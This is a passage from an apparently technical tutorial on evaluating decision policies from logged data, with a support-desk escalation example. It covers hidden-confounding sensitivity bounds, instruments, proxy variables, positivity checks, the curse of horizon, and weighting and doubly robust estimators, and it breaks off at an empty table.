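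The bounds in the last row assume no limit on the confounding. They use the observed outcomes as they are, while everyone else's could be anything from 0 to 1. These bounds are safe, but Namkoong and colleagues note that they are too wide to show which of two actions is better. The useful precision in the rows above comes entirely from the assumed Λ.

### Choosing the limit

An analyst can't estimate Λ from the log, so they have to choose it using knowledge of how people made the decisions. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the decision-makers. At the support desk, the analyst could ask staff how often they escalate a ticket when the customer is still stuck. If they say "about four times in five" and the overall rate is 38%, the ratio of the two odds is about 6.5, which the analyst can use as Λ. Another rough guide is to remove a recorded field and measure how much it shifted the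 odds of escalation, though hidden information could matter more than any recorded field.

Working backwards from the conclusion is often easier. Namkoong and colleagues report the level of confounding at which a conclusion fails, which they call its *design sensitivity*. For the support log that level is about 1.8, so the desk can discuss whether staff plausibly knew something that nearly doubled the odds of escalating, and they obviously did.

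Papers define the limit in different ways, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Namkoong and colleagues use an older measure by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, usually written Γ ("gamma"). It compares two cases with the same recorded history but different hidden information, while Λ compares one such case with the average. In the support log, persisting problems had odds of 4 and fixed ones had odds of 0.25, so Γ is 4/0.25 = 16. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) points out that a limit of √Λ in the marginal model guarantees only a limit of Λ in Rosenbaum's, so a marginal limit of 2 guarantees only Γ ≤ 4.

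*Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) uses yet another definition, in which the potential outcome itself takes the place of u. By that measure, the staff's shift is only about 3, because persistence predicts satisfaction imperfectly. At that level, the bounds are just wide enough to contain both true values.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses the bounds to find the policy with the best worst case, in problems with a single decision. This protects against hidden confounding only up to the chosen limit. It also favors the logging policy's usual actions, because less is unknown about them. In the support log, never escalating is the worse policy, but it has the better worst case at every Λ in the table.

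In a synthetic example from Alvarez and Ferrando's *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), the same preference changes the recommendation. For patients with a medium biomarker reading, the usual calculation gives standard treatment a value of 0.68 and intensive treatment 0.62. The worst-case values are 0.48 and 0.55 respectively, so the cautious rule picks intensive treatment, which 70% of these patients had received in the example's data. A company that follows the cautious rule should expect it to lean towards existing practice.

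### Why many decisions make it worse

Small amounts of confounding add up over a sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme example. A coin toss determines whether each person has a hidden trait, and the outcome is 1 for people with the trait and 0 for everyone else, regardless of the actions taken. At each decision, people with the trait are slightly more likely than others to receive one of two actions (59% versus 41% when Γ = 2).

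The actions here have no effect, so the true value of any policy is 0.5. After one decision, 59% of people who received the favored action have the trait. After ten decisions, 97% of people who received it every time have the trait. An analyst with unlimited data would therefore estimate a value of 0.97 for "always take this action" and 0.03 for "never take it".

Tan's bounds widen in the same way, because each outcome gets one uncertain factor per decision and the factors multiply. If an action has a propensity of 0.5 and Λ = 2, a single factor lies between 0.75 and 1.5, and the product of ten such factors can range from about 0.06 to 58. Averaging conditions on the weights rule out the most extreme combinations, but the possible error still grows with every step. In two simulated environments, Bruns-Smith found that his lower bounds kept moving away from the unconfounded value over 200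 steps. He attributes this to the difficulty of the problem, since his bounds become exact at long horizons.

How long the hidden factor lasts also matters. Bruns-Smith distinguishes factors that are drawn afresh at each step, such as sudden oil price shocks, from those that persist, such as a patient's poverty or undocumented illness. Fresh factors are much easier to handle because an analyst can bound each decision separately, working backwards from the last. In one small simulated problem, the policy's value without confounding was 0.52. With confounding only at the first decision, Bruns-Smith's lower bound was 0.25 if the factor was fresh, while the method of Namkoong and colleagues, which allows the factor to persist, gave a lower bound of 0.04. Some of that gap could come from the different sensitivity models, but in two of the four test environments the Namkoong bounds remained unusable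 even when both methods used the same limit. For support tickets, the persistent case is the realistic one, because a customer's temper or technical skill usually lasts for the whole ticket.

Bounds can still be informative if hidden information affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues argue that this is plausible in sepsis care, where the team makes the first antibiotic decision with poor records and then follows standard protocols. They simulated such patients with Γ = 5 and compared a policy that starts with antibiotics to one that starts without them. Their bounds separated the two policies up to Γ = 5.6, while cruder bounds that ignored the averaging requirement failed to do so at 1.75. The result depends on later decisions following the protocol.

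Alvarez and Ferrando restrict how long the hidden factor can act, so they don't need to choose a limit on its strength. It may influence a treatment and the next recorded state, but has no direct effect after that. They apply this to a hypothetical cohort of a million HIV patients with two treatment decisions, allowing hidden confounding only at the first. The average CD4 count under "always treat" must then lie between 140.1 and 156.4. The average under any of the other three fixed sequences is at most 134.9, so always treating is the best of the four however strong the confounding is. They prove that these bounds are the tightest possible under their assumptions. They treat the distribution of the data as known, so an analyst with a small log would also have to account for sampling error.

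Practical methods for long-lasting hidden factors are still incomplete. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) studies policies that change the probability of a treatment instead of fixing the treatment. It gives the tightest bounds for several decisions under the marginal sensitivity model, but leaves a practical way to estimate them to future work. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) derive such bounds for processes that continue indefinitely. Calculating the bounds is a hard optimization problem, which they solve approximately.

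### Recording what people knew

The simplest remedy is to log the missing information, which in the support example means keeping the persistence column. Staff could also note why they escalated, or the software could save what was on their screen when they decided. This works if the new fields capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if staff fill them in before they see the result.

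Both conditions fail easily. People can't always put their reasons into words, and a reason written down afterwards may be a justification made to fit the outcome. A drop-down menu with "customer upset" as one option won't distinguish mild annoyance from a threat to cancel. Adding new fields also doesn't recover the reasons missing from old logs. Recording some of the missing information still helps, because decisions then depend less on what remains unrecorded, which makes a smaller Λ believable. Randomizing the decision is the only remedy that doesn't require anyone to know what was missing.

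### Instruments

An *instrument* is something that influences the action and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the log again omits whether each problem persists, but a dispatcher randomly reassigns each diagnosed ticket to an eager or a reluctant employee. Eager employees escalate all persisting problems and 40% of fixed ones. Reluctant employees escalate 60% of persisting problems and no fixed ones. Together they escalate at the same rates as before, and the analyst sees the following.

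| Assigned employee | Tickets escalated | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 58% | 0.810 |
| Reluctant | 18% | 0.774 |

The random assignment makes the two groups of tickets comparable. Escalation is 40 percentage points higher in one group, and satisfaction is 0.036 higher. The effect per escalation is therefore 0.036/0.40 = 0.09, which equals the true difference between always and never escalating.

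The calculation is valid only if the instrument changes the action, shares no hidden causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the action. The last condition is the hardest to defend. If eager employees are also friendlier, and this by itself adds 0.02 to satisfaction, the estimate rises from 0.09 to 0.14. Dividing by the difference in how often the two kinds of employee escalate magnifies the error, and a smaller difference would magnify it more.

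These conditions are not enough to determine a policy's value. The answer above is right because eager employees escalate both persisting and fixed problems 40 percentage points more often. Suppose instead that both kinds of employee escalated 20% of fixed problems and differed only on the persisting ones. The same arithmetic would give 0.036/0.12 = 0.30, which is the effect of escalating a persisting problem and more than three times the average effect over all tickets. An analyst must either assume that the instrument shifts decisions equally across the hidden groups or report only bounds on the value.

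Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, combine an instrument with a limit like Λ. They show that this can strengthen conclusions about emergency department use in the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which a lottery gave some people the chance to apply for Medicaid. An analyst can also check the two assumptions together against the data, which can sometimes contradict them.

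With several decisions, an instrument for the first is not enough. An employee who handles a ticket from beginning to end may affect satisfaction through the quality of the diagnosis as well as the decision to escalate, so the example needed a new random assignment after the diagnosis. Alvarez and Ferrando describe two recent methods that use instruments to choose treatment regimes. One requires an instrument that varies over time, and the other can only partially rank the regimes.

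### Proxy variables

*Proximal causal inference* uses two kinds of recorded proxy for the hidden factor. The first may be related to the action but must not affect the outcome except through the action. The second may be related to the outcome but must not be affected by the action or the first proxy. The two proxies must also be unrelated to each other once the hidden factor is fixed.

In the support example, the first trace could be an alarm that staff see but customers don't, and that often goes off when a problem persists. The second could be a software flag, which staff don't see, for an unhappy tone in the customer's reply to the diagnosis. Suppose the software flags 80% of customers with a persisting problem and 20% of the others, and the analyst doesn't know these rates. The escalated tickets look like this.

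| Escalated tickets | Number | Flagged as unhappy | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 100 | 74% | 0.63 |
| No alarm | 90 | 40% | 0.80 |

Simply adjusting for the flag gives a value of 0.74 for always escalating, which is only a little closer to the true 0.81 than the raw 0.71. The proximal method looks instead for two numbers, h₁ for flagged tickets and h₀ for unflagged ones, that reproduce the average satisfaction in both rows:

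0.74 h₁ + 0.26 h₀ = 0.63

0.40 h₁ + 0.60 h₀ = 0.80

The solution is h₁ = 0.5 and h₀ = 1. Statisticians call this pair a *bridge function*. Over all 500 diagnosed tickets the flag rate is 38%, so the value of always escalating is

0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 1 = 0.81

This works because the bridge function's average within each hidden group also matches that group's satisfaction level after escalation in the original table. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for persisting problems and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9 for fixed ones. The analyst can apply the function to every ticket because escalating does not change whether the software has flagged the customer's reply.

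The method fails if the traces contain too little information about the hidden factor. If the flag rate were the same with and without an alarm, the two equations would not have a unique solution. The formal requirement, called *completeness*, is roughly that any difference in the hidden factor must show up in the traces. A yes-or-no flag can handle a hidden factor with two levels, but not persistence and anger together, which make four combinations. The method also fails if the alarm slows down the chat and annoys customers, or if staff can see the flag and respond to it.

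Real examples are open to similar objections. *On Multiple Robustness of Proximal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Gao, Bai and Cui, 2025) describes a study of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, with the number of tender joints as the outcome. The trace on the action side is a blood marker of inflammation that doctors often check before choosing a treatment. The trace on the outcome side is the patient's overall assessment, which Gao and colleagues say doctors seldom use directly. That assumption would fail if doctors chose treatments based partly on how patients said they felt.

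With several decisions, the equations are nested, and small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. Gao and colleagues reduce the nesting by splitting the estimation between two kinds of bridge function. Their estimator for K decisions works if any one of K + 1 sets of these functions is correctly specified, but every set relies on valid traces.

Li, Han and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to processes without a fixed end in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*. They use the previous observation and action as the trace on the action side, so the analyst has to find only the other kind. This requires assuming that the previous step affects the current reward only through the current state and action. A customer still annoyed about yesterday's wait would violate this assumption unless the state includes the annoyance. For a German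 study of families, where the action is time spent together, they suggest housing and working conditions as the other trace. But working conditions could easily affect how much time a family spends together, and the method assumes there is no such effect beyond what the state already explains.

### Information that is in the log but not available at deployment

Sometimes the log records an important variable that the new policy can't use. The law may forbid a lender from using a customer's background, or a support agent may lack access to the tool that checks whether a problem persists. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for sequences of decisions. The problem, called *runtime confounding*, is less serious than missing data because the analyst can still adjust for the variable.

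Deleting the column because the new agent won't have it would be a mistake. An agent that can't see persistence has two simple options after a diagnosis, always escalating and never escalating. Without the column, the analyst would again rank never escalating first and deploy it, even though always escalating is better.

Kim and colleagues express the correction as an importance weight for each decision:

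probability of the action under the new policy, given what it can see ÷ probability of the action under the logging policy, given everything in the log

For "always escalate", the numerator of each escalated ticket's weight is 1. The denominator is 0.8 if the problem persists and 0.2 if it is fixed. These weights give an estimate of 0.81. Using the overall escalation rate of 0.38 as the denominator for every ticket gives 0.71 again. The method still requires that the full log has no hidden confounding. Training the agent to imitate staff who could see persistence raises a separate problem, because the agent lacks the information needed to choose which of their decisions to copy.

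A log that contains the variable can also be used to estimate what the agent loses by not seeing it. Kim and colleagues use half of the log to learn the best policy with the variable and the best policy without it, and the other half to estimate the difference in value. The variable is worth supplying if that difference is larger than the cost of supplying it. Their test does not work when the two learned policies are identical, because the difference then has no variation. In the support example, an agent that escalates everything loses no satisfaction by not seeing the variable, so the variable's only benefit would be to spare the specialists unnecessary work.

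## Checking that the log covers what the new policy would do

A log can't show the result of an action staff never took, even if it records everything they knew. The positivity condition rules out such gaps, and an analyst can check much of it in the log, unlike the assumption that there is no hidden confounding. The remedy depends on why an action is missing.

### Structural and practical violations

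Suppose the support desk forbids staff from escalating a problem that persists after a full diagnosis. The true propensity of escalating is then zero, which is a *structural violation* of positivity for any policy that would escalate there. If staff may escalate but do so only 1% of the time, the propensity is positive and the shortage of examples is a *practical violation*. The support log has 150 tickets with this history. At 1%, they would include one or two escalations on average, with a 22% chance of none. A log ten times as large would include about 15, whereas more tickets collected under the ban would still include none.

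Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, describe structural violations as a problem of identifiability, because even unlimited data would not determine the answer. They describe practical violations as a problem of estimability, because the answer exists but the sample has too few relevant cases to estimate it reliably. The distinction can be unclear. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to a patient with a known allergy, so the probability of treatment isn't exactly zero, but few people would want an estimate that rests on those mistakes.

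An analyst often can't tell from the log alone which kind of violation it has. Zivich and colleagues give an example of 246 people, in which all 15 members of one subgroup received treatment. It may be that nobody in that subgroup can go untreated, or that 1% do and the sample happened to include none of them. If 1% go untreated, a sample of 15 would contain no untreated person 86% of the time. To find out which is true, the analyst has to read the rules or ask the people who worked under them. For an AI agent, checking the permissions in force at the time may be enough.

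More data also helps less than the 1% example suggests. Zivich and colleagues note that a larger sample does not remove practical violations when the history includes a continuous variable such as exact age, because exact values seldom repeat. The full text of a conversation seldom repeats either. Unless the analyst groups similar histories or fits a model, nearly every history in the log will have only one action.

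### How a fitted model hides the gap

Zivich and colleagues consider a logistic regression in which two yes-or-no variables separately shift the odds of treatment. Fitted to their table of the 246 people, it gives members of the all-treated subgroup about a 6% chance of going untreated, when the true chance is 0% or 1%. The software never divides by zero, so it returns an estimate without a warning. A random forest, a more flexible method, gives similar probabilities if each of its final groups must contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it can put the chance at exactly zero, and the calculation then fails, which alerts the analyst to the problem.

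Outcome models extrapolate too. Under the ban on escalating after a failed diagnosis, the support table has seven rows instead of eight. A regression on diagnosis, persistence, escalation and the combination of the last two fits all seven exactly and predicts a satisfaction of 0.6 for the missing row. That number comes entirely from quick-fix tickets. But specialists may have little to add once a full diagnosis has failed, and the true figure could be 0.3, the same as without escalation. Diagnosing first and escalating persisting problems would then be worth

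0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.72

instead of 0.81, which is no better than starting with a quick fix. If the analyst assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, the value could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.93.

Wang and Tom note that extrapolation from a model can replace positivity if the model is restrictive enough. The analyst then has to assume the model holds where there are no data, and a good fit elsewhere is weak evidence that it does.

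### Why long sequences run out of matches

A log can cover each decision well and still contain almost no sequences that follow the new policy from start to finish. Suppose that at every step, whatever the history, staff have a 90% chance of taking the action that a fixed target policy would take. The chance that a logged sequence of T steps matches that policy throughout is 0.9ᵀ.

| Steps per log | Average number of full matches in 10,000 logs |
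|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 3,487 |
| 50 | 52 |
| 100 | 0.27 |

To expect 52 matches at 100 steps, the company would need nearly two million logs.

If the target policy chooses at random, outright mismatches are avoided, but the estimate still loses precision. Suppose staff choose between two actions with equal probability and the target policy chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each step then multiplies a log's importance weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 100 steps the weights vary so much that 10,000 logs give an estimate about as precise as 200 logs collected under the target policy would.

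*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon". Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, proved a general version for the simplest estimator, which multiplies each log's total reward by its weight. They assume that the process settles into a stable long-run pattern under the logging policy, and that the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities stays within fixed limits. For a single log with enough steps,

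variance ≥ (V²/4) · exp(κT) − V²

where V is the target policy's value and κ is a positive number that rises with the average difference between the policies. Averaging over n logs divides the variance by n, which can't keep up with exponential growth in T. Liu and colleagues also show that the weight of a typical log shrinks exponentially towards zero. The estimator is still correct on average, but only because an extremely rare log gets an enormous weight. Most samples will contain no such log and give a value that is far too low.

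The usual solution is the Markov assumption, under which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A log then remains useful after its actions depart from the target policy. An analyst can weight the outcome at step 40 by how often the target policy would reach that state and take that action, divided by how often the logging policy does, regardless of what staff did at step 3. Liu and colleagues show that the variance then grows at most in proportion to T², where T is the number of steps, if these ratios are bounded and the analyst knows them. Total reward usually grows in proportion to T, so the relative error stays roughly constant. In practice the analyst has to estimate the ratios, which adds error. Short problems may not benefit at all. In one two-step example, the variance is 0.32 with exact state ratios and 0.23 with ordinary weights.

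Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that the Markov assumption alone isn't enough for reliable evaluation when a process continues indefinitely. If the way states and rewards follow from actions can change over time, in some cases reliable evaluation is impossible unless the target policy stays close to the logging policy. If this relationship stays constant, even a single very long log can be enough, because every step gives more information about the same process.

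Support tickets and agent runs fit these assumptions poorly. Customers remember earlier messages, and the tenth reply serves a different purpose from the first. Including the whole history in the state makes the Markov assumption true, but it brings back the original problem, because the ratio for a complete history is the product of all its weights.

### Diagnostics

An analyst can start by plotting histograms of the propensities separately for each decision point and type of history, because pooling them can hide a zero. Under the ban, for example, staff would still escalate 14% of all diagnosed tickets, but they would never escalate one whose problem wasn't fixed. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* also recommends separate checks at each time point, because the group still under study changes over time.

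The next check is to look at the largest weights. For a fixed policy, a ticket whose logged actions all match the policy gets a weight of 1 divided by the product of its propensities, and every other ticket gets 0. In the original support log, a matching ticket has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 if staff ran a full diagnosis and then escalated a problem that persisted. If they instead escalated a problem that was already solved, the weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10.

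The *effective sample size* summarizes how unequal the weights are:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It equals the number of matching tickets if they all have the same weight, and approaches 1 if one ticket has nearly all the weight. The two policies below have the same value, but the log supports one of them much better.

| After a full diagnosis | Matching tickets | Weights | Effective sample size | Estimated value |
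|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate only if it persists | 400 | 2.5 for all | 400 | 0.81 |
| Always escalate | 190 | 2.5 for 120 tickets, 10 for 70 | 129 | 0.81 |

The effective sample size can be far smaller for real policies. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, used records of 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Matsson repeatedly learned a treatment policy from half of the records and evaluated it on the other half. On average, the 779 patient histories in the evaluation half had an effective sample size of 3. Giving every treatment at least a 1% chance under the new policy raised this only to 5.

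Calculating the effective sample size separately for each source of weights can show which source reduces it most. In an application in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), most of the reduction came from censoring people who stopped following the treatment strategy, and less came from the initial choice of treatment. Shorter follow-up lessened the reduction from censoring because more people stay on a treatment for one year than for five.

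However, effective sample size doesn't show when an action is missing entirely. Under the ban, the policy "diagnose first, then escalate only if it persists" would match 280 tickets, all with fixed problems and a weight of 2.5. Their effective sample size looks fine at 280, and their average satisfaction is 0.9, well above the 0.81 in the original example. The mistake can be seen in the average weight, which should be about 1 over the whole log but is 0.7 here, because the 30% of diagnosed problems that persist are missing from the matched tickets.

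The last check is therefore to work out the target policy's action for every logged history and count how often nobody took that action in a comparable case. In this example, the count is 150 of the 500 diagnosed tickets. In long logs, the count can miss many such cases because the log also lacks the histories that would follow an unseen action. The count also depends on which cases are treated as comparable, which is especially hard to decide for language-model logs.

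These checks are needed even when the confidence interval is narrow. In *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) warn that sparse data can increase bias without increasing variance. To assess this bias, they use a *parametric bootstrap*, in which the analyst fits models to the log, simulates many new logs from them, and measures how far the estimates fall from the value that the models imply. A large gap suggests that the estimate from the real log may also be biased, because the real log is unlikely to be easier to estimate from than one simulated from known models.

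### Responses, and what each one changes

Petersen and colleagues describe the available responses as trade-offs between staying close to the original question and being able to answer it.

*Trimming* removes cases with poor coverage, which changes the population. If staff could never escalate tickets from customers on the free plan, the desk can exclude those tickets at time zero and estimate the new policy's value for paying customers only. It can't exclude diagnosed tickets whose problem persisted, because that would select on a consequence of the first decision and give the misleading 0.9 again.

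Capping the largest weights keeps every ticket in the analysis, but its effect on the estimate is harder to describe. For "always escalate" after a diagnosis, capping weights at 5 raises the effective sample size from 129 to 169 and lowers the estimated value from 0.81 to 0.76. In simulations from *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations*, mild capping made estimates more stable, while aggressive capping usually added bias.

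Another response is to keep the population and evaluate only policies that choose common actions. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a decision tree that predicts clinicians' choices. Each final branch contains patients whom clinicians tended to treat similarly. The new policy chooses among the k most common treatments in the patient's branch, in their usual proportions. With k = 1, it always gives the most common one. For the support desk's second decision, k = 1 produces the manager's rule, since staff escalate most persisting problems and leave most fixed ones alone.

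A variant chooses whichever of the k treatments had the best average outcome in that branch. Matsson's thesis compares these policies with others on records of sepsis patients, using a score that rewards survival and penalizes death.

| Policy for sepsis | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common, usual proportions | 75.1 | 629 |
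| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 7 |
| Deep Q-network (a reinforcement learning method) | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Treatment chosen at random | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment gets the highest estimated value, an absurd result that shows why such an estimate means little without its effective sample size. The policies with good coverage have only small estimated gains over practice. For the most common treatment, the middle half of the estimates over repeated splits of the data ran from 66.8 to 82.9, so even its gain is uncertain.

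The arthritis results are stronger. The most common treatment had an estimated value of 0.7, compared with −1.1 for actual practice, and an effective sample size of 406 out of 779. On this scale, disease activity would be about 1.8 points lower on average. Confounding by indication could still explain some of the difference, if doctors reserve unusual drugs for patients who worry them. Matsson acknowledges that both datasets may have hidden confounding.

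*Incremental interventions*, which the statistician Edward Kennedy introduced in 2019, change the question by asking what would happen if the logging policy shifted slightly. The new policy multiplies the odds of an action by a chosen number δ, so a propensity π becomes

δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

If π is 0 or 1, the intervention leaves it unchanged, so it never requires an action that the logging policy rules out. For diagnosed support tickets, doubling the odds of escalation would raise the escalation rate from 80% to 89% for persisting problems and from 20% to 33% for fixed ones. Average satisfaction would rise from 0.792 to 0.80. This estimate may be useful if the desk is considering nudging staff to escalate more often, but it is not the value of always escalating.

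Small shifts still add up over a long sequence. If staff take an action half the time at each of 50 steps, doubling its odds at every step reduces 10,000 logs to an effective sample size of about 52. This is the same as for the fixed policy that staff matched 90% of the time. Raising the odds by only 10% leaves about 8,900. An analyst with long logs can therefore evaluate only very small changes at each step.

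For numerical actions, such as a drug dose or the size of a refund, exact values rarely repeat, so coverage is harder to check. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, propose a diagnostic that shows how well the data support a given question for each person. Where support is weak, the analyst can change the question, for example by asking about a smaller change in dose.

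*Pessimism* is a way of choosing a policy when coverage is uneven. It subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value, with a larger penalty where the log has less information. Suppose 150 problems persisted after a diagnosis and staff escalated only 4 of them. Satisfaction averaged 0.6 for those 4 and 0.3 for the other 146. With a penalty of 1/√n for an action seen n times, escalating scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10 and not escalating scores 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22. The pessimistic policy doesn't escalate, even if escalating is better. If staff had escalated 25 of the problems with the same average satisfaction, escalating would score 0.40 and the policy would choose it. More data shrinks this penalty, but it narrows the worst-case bounds for hidden confounding only up to a point.

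Many learning algorithms use this principle, and *POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to treatment regimes that depend on the full history. It first estimates how a patient's state changes after each history and treatment. It then calculates Γ, a bound on the error of that estimate, and replaces the estimated reward r with r − cΓ, where c sets the degree of pessimism. Finally, it searches for the policy with the highest total penalized reward.

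Zhang and colleagues replace full positivity with *partial coverage*, which requires the log to cover the situations that the best policy would produce but allows gaps elsewhere. When the next state depends linearly on known features of the history and treatment, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of decisions. Doubling the number of decisions then takes about 16 times as much data, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case for this type of model. This growth is far slower than exponential, but it relies on the model to apply what is learned from some histories to others. Their simulations also favored the method, because the simulated logging policy took the better of the two actions at least 55% of the time.

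## Estimating a policy's value from the log

The g-formula gave an average satisfaction of 0.81 for the policy of diagnosing every ticket and then escalating only the problems that persisted. The calculation needed only a few averages and frequencies from a small table. Most logs contain too many histories for such a table, so an analyst has to model how staff chose their actions, how outcomes follow from those actions, or both. An estimator that relies on one model generally gives a wrong answer when that model is wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both models, and with enough data it gives the right answer if either model is correct. All of these estimators assume that the log covers the policy and has no hidden confounding.

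### Weighting the matching tickets

*Inverse probability weighting* uses only the tickets that staff happened to handle as the target policy would have. If the policy involves no randomness, a ticket's importance weight w is again 1/(π₁π₂) when both actions match the policy and 0 otherwise, where π₁ and π₂ are the propensities of the two logged actions. The plain estimate is the sum of the weighted outcomes divided by the number of tickets:

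V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ

Each matching ticket also represents similar tickets that staff handled differently. If staff follow the policy on 40% of tickets of a given kind, each of those tickets is counted 2.5 times so that together they represent the whole group. In the support log, 400 of the 1,000 tickets match "full diagnosis, then escalate only if it persists", and each has a weight of 2.5. Their average satisfaction is 0.81, so the estimate is 2.5 × 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.81.

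The plain estimate is right on average if the propensities are right, but it depends on how many tickets happen to match. Another log of 1,000 tickets might contain 420 matches with the same average satisfaction. The estimate would then be 0.85, although nothing about the customers had changed. The *self-normalized* version avoids this by dividing by the total weight:

V̂ = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This gives 0.81 in both logs, but the estimate is somewhat biased in small samples. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes the extreme case, which here would be a log with only one ticket and a target policy that gives every action some probability. That ticket's normalized weight is always 1, so on average the estimate equals the logging policy's value. As the number of tickets grows, the average estimate moves towards the target policy's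 value.

Self-normalization can also hide a mistake in the propensities. Suppose the analyst assumes that staff make both decisions by tossing a coin, which gives every matching ticket a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. The plain estimate becomes 1.30, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. The self-normalized estimate is still 0.81, because every weight is too large by the same factor. For "diagnose, then always escalate", the correct weights are 2.5 for persisting problems and 10 for fixed ones. Using 4 for both gives a self-normalized estimate of 0.71 instead of 0.81, an error that is hard to notice because 0.71 is a plausible value.

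When parts of the outcome arrive along the way, an analyst can weight each part by only the decisions that came before it. If the support desk also counted the cost of staff time spent on the first action, that cost would need only the first decision's weight of 2, and all 500 diagnosed tickets would contribute to the estimate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes the self-normalized form of this per-decision weighting as the most practical weighting estimator.

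### Modeling outcomes backwards

The alternative is to model the outcomes without using propensities. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *fitted Q-evaluation*. It has four steps when there are two decisions.

1. Fit a model Q̂₂ that predicts satisfaction from the history and the second action.
2. For every ticket, use Q̂₂ to predict satisfaction if staff had followed the policy at the second decision, whatever they really did.
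3. Fit a model Q̂₁ that predicts this number from the initial information and the first action.
4. Use Q̂₁ to predict the result of the policy's first action for every ticket, and average the predictions.

Q-learning looks for the best policy, so in step 2 it uses the action with the highest prediction instead of the target policy's action.

In the support log, step 2 assigns 0.6 to every persisting problem and 0.9 to every fixed one. The 500 diagnosed tickets include 150 persisting problems and 350 fixed ones, so step 3 gives 0.81 for a full diagnosis. The calculation uses all 500 tickets, including the 100 on which staff departed from the rule at the second decision.

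The weakness is that a reasonable-looking model can be wrong about the effect of a decision. Suppose the analyst fits a linear regression of satisfaction on diagnosis, persistence and escalation, without letting the effect of escalation depend on persistence. In the log, escalation adds 0.3 to satisfaction for persisting problems and nothing for fixed ones. The regression averages these into a benefit of 0.135 for everyone, which gives the following estimates.

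| After a full diagnosis | Outcome model's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate only if it persists | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Always escalate | 0.88 | 0.81 |

If the desk relied on the model, it would send every ticket to the specialists for no benefit. Jiang and Li warn that this kind of bias is generally difficult to quantify from the data, which makes estimates based only on an outcome model hard to trust.

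### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's prediction and uses weighting to correct it. With one decision, each case contributes

Q̂(H, d) + w(Y − Q̂(H, A))

where Q̂(H, d) is the prediction for the policy's action. The term in brackets is the model's error on the action that was taken. Weighting these errors estimates how far off the predictions are over the whole log.

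With two decisions, the analyst does this twice, beginning with the last. Let w₂ be 1/π₂ if the second action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. Each ticket then gets a corrected value

G₂ = Q̂₂(H₂, d₂) + w₂(Y − Q̂₂(H₂, A₂))

which estimates the customer's satisfaction if staff had followed the policy at the second decision. It can therefore replace the outcome at the first decision, where w₁ is defined in the same way:

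G₁ = Q̂₁(H₁, d₁) + w₁(G₂ − Q̂₁(H₁, A₁))

The estimated policy value is the average of G₁ over all tickets. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the full two-stage form:

V̂ = average of { Q̂₁(H₁, d₁) + w₁[Q̂₂(H₂, d₂) − Q̂₁(H₁, A₁)] + w₁w₂[Y − Q̂₂(H₂, A₂)] }

Jiang and Li derive their estimator for longer sequences this way, treating every step as a problem with a single decision.

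The correction repairs both estimates from the faulty regression. For "escalate only if it persists", the regression's predictions on matching tickets are too low by 0.033 for persisting problems and 0.027 for fixed ones. The weighted errors add 0.029 to the original estimate of 0.781, giving 0.81. For "always escalate", the weighted errors subtract 0.066 from the original 0.876, which also gives 0.81.

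Even a crude outcome model can work if the weights are right. The table below uses a model that predicts 0.5 for every ticket and the weight of 4 from the coin-toss assumption.

| Outcome model | Weight of matching tickets | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
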